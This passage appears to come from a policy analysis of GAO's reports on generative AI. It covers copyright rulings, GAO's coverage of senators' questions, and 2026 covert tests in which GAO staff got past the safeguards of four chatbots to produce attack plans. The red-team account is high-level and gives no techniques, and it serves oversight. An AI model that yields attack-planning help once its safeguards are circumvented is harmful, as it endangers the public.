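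Federal judges issued three early rulings in 2025. In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a competing research tool. That tool did not generate text, so the decision applies less directly to chatbots.

In June, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that it was fair use to train Claude on books and to scan printed books the company had bought, but not to download millions of pirated copies for a permanent library. Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the authors had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books, though he thought authors with better evidence would often win.

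All three rulings came from trial courts and do not bind other judges, so they did not settle the question, but they gave developers a strong reason to pay for the books they use. The two cases over books also revealed facts that the companies' model cards had omitted, including their downloads from pirate libraries. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that part of the data comes from "acquired physical texts". This probably means printed books that it bought and scanned, a practice Alsup allowed, but Anthropic does not give their titles or number.

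## How the report was received and what GAO did next

The October 2024 report attracted little attention. Coverage came mostly from trade and policy sites and largely restated GAO's findings. GAO returned to generative AI several times over the next two years, and in 2026 its own staff tested the safeguards of four popular AI platforms.

### A quiet reception

Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development* is a fair example of the coverage. The site, which reports on identity technology, described GAO as "particularly critical" of developers' transparency about their training data. GAO had written, more mildly, that the details were "not entirely available to the public." The article mostly quotes the report and includes no comment from a company or an independent expert. It also wrongly places Peters in the House of Representatives.

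Searches found no public comment on the report from Markey, Peters or any of the eight companies, no scholarly assessment of it, and no bill or hearing that drew on it.

Markey did respond to the next report in the series, on the environmental and human effects of generative AI, which GAO published on 22 April 2025. Six days later the Office of Senator Markey (2025) issued a statement applauding it. Markey saw "a Dickensian quality" in AI's many environmental benefits and harms, and urged Congress to pass his Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act. The bill, which he and three other members had introduced in February 2024, would direct NIST to develop standards for measuring AI's environmental effects and would create a voluntary framework for developers to report them.

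The April report was probably more useful to Markey. GAO had found that companies generally do not report details of the energy and water that generative AI uses, which is the problem his bill addresses. A month before the October 2024 report, according to Biometric Update, he had introduced a related bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, partly to ensure that companies test algorithms before and after deployment. But in the October report GAO had not determined whether developers' tests work and had offered no policy options, so he had less to quote. The timing, two weeks before a general election, probably did not help either.

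### The senators' thirteen questions

The 2024 report covered only some of the questions in the senators' letter of June 2023. GAO took up others in the April 2025 report, a July 2025 report on federal agencies, and a short note on malicious use that December, *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025). The covert tests followed in spring 2026.

The ratings in this table are a judgement about how much of the senators' request GAO covered. "Fully" means that GAO addressed what they asked, even if it made a mistake or did not establish that a defence works.

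| | What the senators asked | Answer in October 2024 | Later GAO work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How far do leading developers follow key practices for disclosing training data and model architectures? | Partly: covers data, not architectures | April 2025, in passing |
| 2 | What are the key practices for disclosing how developers test and audit models, and do developers follow them? | Partly: describes tests, not standards for disclosing them | None directly |
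| 3 | How does commercial pressure affect the time for testing before release? | Not at all | December 2025, in a sentence on incentives |
| 4 | How can developers protect training data from poisoning? | Fully, with a mistake about checking web addresses | None evident |
| 5 | When can people extract training data from a model, and what can developers do about it? | Partly: lists precautions, not the conditions for extraction | April 2025, on privacy |
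| 6 | How can prompt injection or jailbreaking cause harmful output, and what are the defences? | Fully, for prompts that a user types | December 2025 and the 2026 tests |
| 7 | How do developers protect their models from theft? | Not at all | None evident |
| 8 | How do models depend on human data workers, and how does harmful material affect those workers? | Not at all | None evident |
| 9 | What harms do vulnerable groups face, and how do providers respond? | Not at all | April 2025, in general terms |
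| 10 | What are the environmental effects? | Not at all | April 2025 |
| 11 | What is known about federal agencies' research into generative AI and their use of it? | Not at all | July 2025 |
| 12 | Which frameworks guide the agencies' use? | Not at all | July 2025 |
| 13 | What are the risks of injury, death or human extinction, and how can people address them? | Partly: names dangers that developers test for, without assessing them | April 2025, on unsafe systems, and the 2026 tests |

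By this count GAO answered two questions fully, four partly and seven not at all. It had deliberately left the subjects of questions 9 to 12 for later reports.

The other three omissions concern the developers, so the October report was the natural place to address them. Interviews would have been a poor way to learn whether commercial pressure shortens testing, because a company's representative is unlikely to volunteer that it cut tests short to meet a launch date. GAO would have needed schedules and internal messages, which it had no clear power to demand.

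GAO had a better opportunity to ask about the theft of model weights. The companies had promised the White House that they would protect the weights, and they could have described their security in general terms without revealing details. Wang and colleagues later found that companies had published less evidence on this promise than on any other.

On data workers, GAO says only that human trainers provide some of the training data.

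GAO does not explain why it omitted these three questions. In their letter to GAO, Markey and Peters had offered to work with its staff to adjust the scope, so they may have agreed to drop the questions.

### Relying on the companies' word

Overall, the report can fairly be criticized for mostly repeating what companies say about themselves. A developer that wanted to look responsible would have little reason to object to being listed among firms that use red teaming, expert review and continuous monitoring. Readers may also give the companies' claims more credit because an independent agency published them.

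GAO can reasonably reply that it "was asked to describe" commercial development, and it was open about what it had not evaluated. Congress can find a description of an industry useful even if nobody has yet audited that industry.

The reply is weaker on what the senators wanted to know. In their letter, they asked whether developers follow key practices for disclosing their testing. Answering that requires a judgement about developers' conduct, which a list of common practices does not provide.

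GAO also left its most important caveat, that it did not evaluate the practices, out of the parts people are most likely to read: the "Key Takeaways" on the report's first page and the online summary. In both, GAO says the practices "facilitate responsible development", which sounds like a finding that they help. Biometric Update quoted GAO's narrower statement that it could not evaluate how companies curate their data, but omitted the general caveat.

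The criticism therefore applies more to how GAO presented the report than to its decision to write a descriptive one. GAO could still have gathered some evidence of its own, since anyone can open an account with a commercial chatbot and try its safeguards. That would have tested one of the companies' claims without their cooperation, though it would not have revealed how a company selects its data or how many faults its red team misses.

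### The reports of 2025

In April 2025 GAO faced the same lack of information. It wrote that definitive statements about the risks to people were hard to make, partly because private developers do not disclose some key technical information. According to *GAO Issues Report on Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, GAO examined five risks to people: unsafe systems, poor protection of personal data, weak cybersecurity, unintended bias, and too little accountability.

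The environmental figures had similar gaps. Most estimates covered the electricity used to train models and the resulting carbon emissions, but few covered water use. GAO cited International Energy Agency figures that data centres used about 4% of US electricity in 2022 and might use 6% in 2026. Generative AI's share of that was unclear because data centres also run other software.

This time GAO offered policy options. On the environment, policymakers could improve data collection and reporting or encourage more efficient hardware and models. On human effects, they could encourage the use of existing risk frameworks, or support the sharing of best practices and the setting of standards. In both areas they could also make no changes. GAO acknowledges that companies may not want to release information they consider proprietary. The examples in its summary rely on encouragement and voluntary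 action, so a company that refused to share such details with GAO in 2024 could still refuse under any of these options.

In its option on best practices, GAO suggested that industry or standards bodies could identify where such practices would be most useful, and warned that reaching agreement could take a lot of time and money. If there was still no agreement on what good practice was, GAO had been right to call the developers' practices only "common" in its October report.

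The July 2025 report, the fourth in the series, covered the federal government's own use of generative AI. GAO examined 12 agencies, 11 of which had to publish inventories of how they use AI. The number of generative AI uses in those inventories rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. About 61% of the 2024 uses supported internal work, such as writing and searching for information. Thirty percent of all the 2024 uses were still ideas with a stated purpose and requirements, and another 27% were being bought or built.

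GAO could check this information in ways it could not check the developers' claims. Its staff searched the inventories for duplicate and missing entries and asked agencies to confirm which uses involved generative AI. They found errors, and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not reply in time, but GAO judged the data reliable enough for a general overview. The work followed government auditing standards and took 13 months, compared with about four months for the October 2024 report.

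The agencies told GAO they used several frameworks, including NIST's framework for managing AI risks and GAO's own accountability framework. They also named Executive Order 14110 and a memorandum from the White House budget office, but the Trump administration had withdrawn both by the time GAO published. GAO's answer to question 12 was therefore partly out of date, though all 12 agencies said they were working to meet the new requirements.

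Federal agencies also had trouble understanding the models they used. Defense Department officials told GAO that it was still unclear how generative AI systems arrive at certain outputs, and GAO noted that the algorithms involved are often undocumented. Better disclosure by developers would solve only part of this problem, because even a full description of a model's training data would not explain why it gave a particular answer.

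In the December 2025 note on malicious use, GAO listed the October 2024 report among its related work and added two points. It said that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, and that developers' incentives are "primarily focused on improving performance" rather than on security. The comment on incentives is the closest GAO has come to answering the senators' question about commercial pressure, but it is a single sentence without evidence, and it does not show that any company cut its testing short. Companies also have some commercial reason to invest in security, because a public failure can drive away customers.

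GAO ended the note with questions for policymakers, including how far generative AI systems follow existing guidance. Markey and Peters had asked GAO much the same question two and a half years earlier.

### The covert tests of 2026

Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked GAO to review the malicious use of AI. GAO chose the four most used generative AI platforms as of April 2026. Three belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which GAO had interviewed for the 2024 report, and the fourth, Grok, belongs to SpaceXAI. GAO dated the resulting report 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November.

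GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, but its staff got past them on all four.

The press took much more interest than it had in 2024. On the day of release, ABC News published *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), Dille published *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026), and Gliha and Freeman published *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (2026). Hassan commented publicly the same day.

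The tests provided a kind of direct evidence missing from the 2024 report. GAO watched the safeguards fail, then checked the results through its own research and interviews with experts. The tests show that a determined user could defeat each platform's safeguards at the time. They provide much less evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because GAO ran the experiment only once on each platform, according to ABC News.

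Four runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If every attempt had the same 47% chance of success on every platform, all four would still succeed about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, then, GAO's result rules out only success rates below about 47%. The exact rate matters less to an attacker who can keep trying than to anyone who wants to know whether safeguards are improving.

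Readers also cannot use the 2026 results to rank the companies, because GAO did not set all four platforms the same task and labeled the results with randomly assigned letters instead of platform names. It also removed details from the published report to prevent misuse. The anonymity withholds less from readers than it did in 2024, because GAO named the four platforms it tested and got past the safeguards on every one, so the main finding applies to each company.

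GAO says that the information it obtained "wasn't new", but that the platforms put it together within hours rather than weeks or months. The danger GAO describes therefore comes mainly from saving time and filling gaps in a user's knowledge. GAO could have measured that benefit by giving the same task to people working without AI, but its summary mentions no such comparison. GAO does acknowledge that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

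There is some evidence outside the tests that AI helps less skilled attackers. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, which came out two days after the covert tests, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in a widespread cyberattack in February 2026. That case comes from industry reporting and concerns a different kind of harm, so it does not confirm the test results, but it makes GAO's general concern more plausible.

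All four companies sent written comments, which GAO printed with its report. According to ABC News, they told GAO that they continually test their systems, update and expand their safeguards, and use several layers of security to catch wrongdoing. They also said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO shared its findings with the companies that asked for them, which should have helped those companies find the weaknesses GAO staff had used.

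Kevin Walsh, a GAO director who was also a contact for the 2024 report, acknowledged the companies' assurances but told reporters that "in its current state, this technology can be dangerous". GAO's summary does not mention a second round of tests. Until someone repeats the tests, the companies' statements are the only evidence that the safeguards have improved since the spring.
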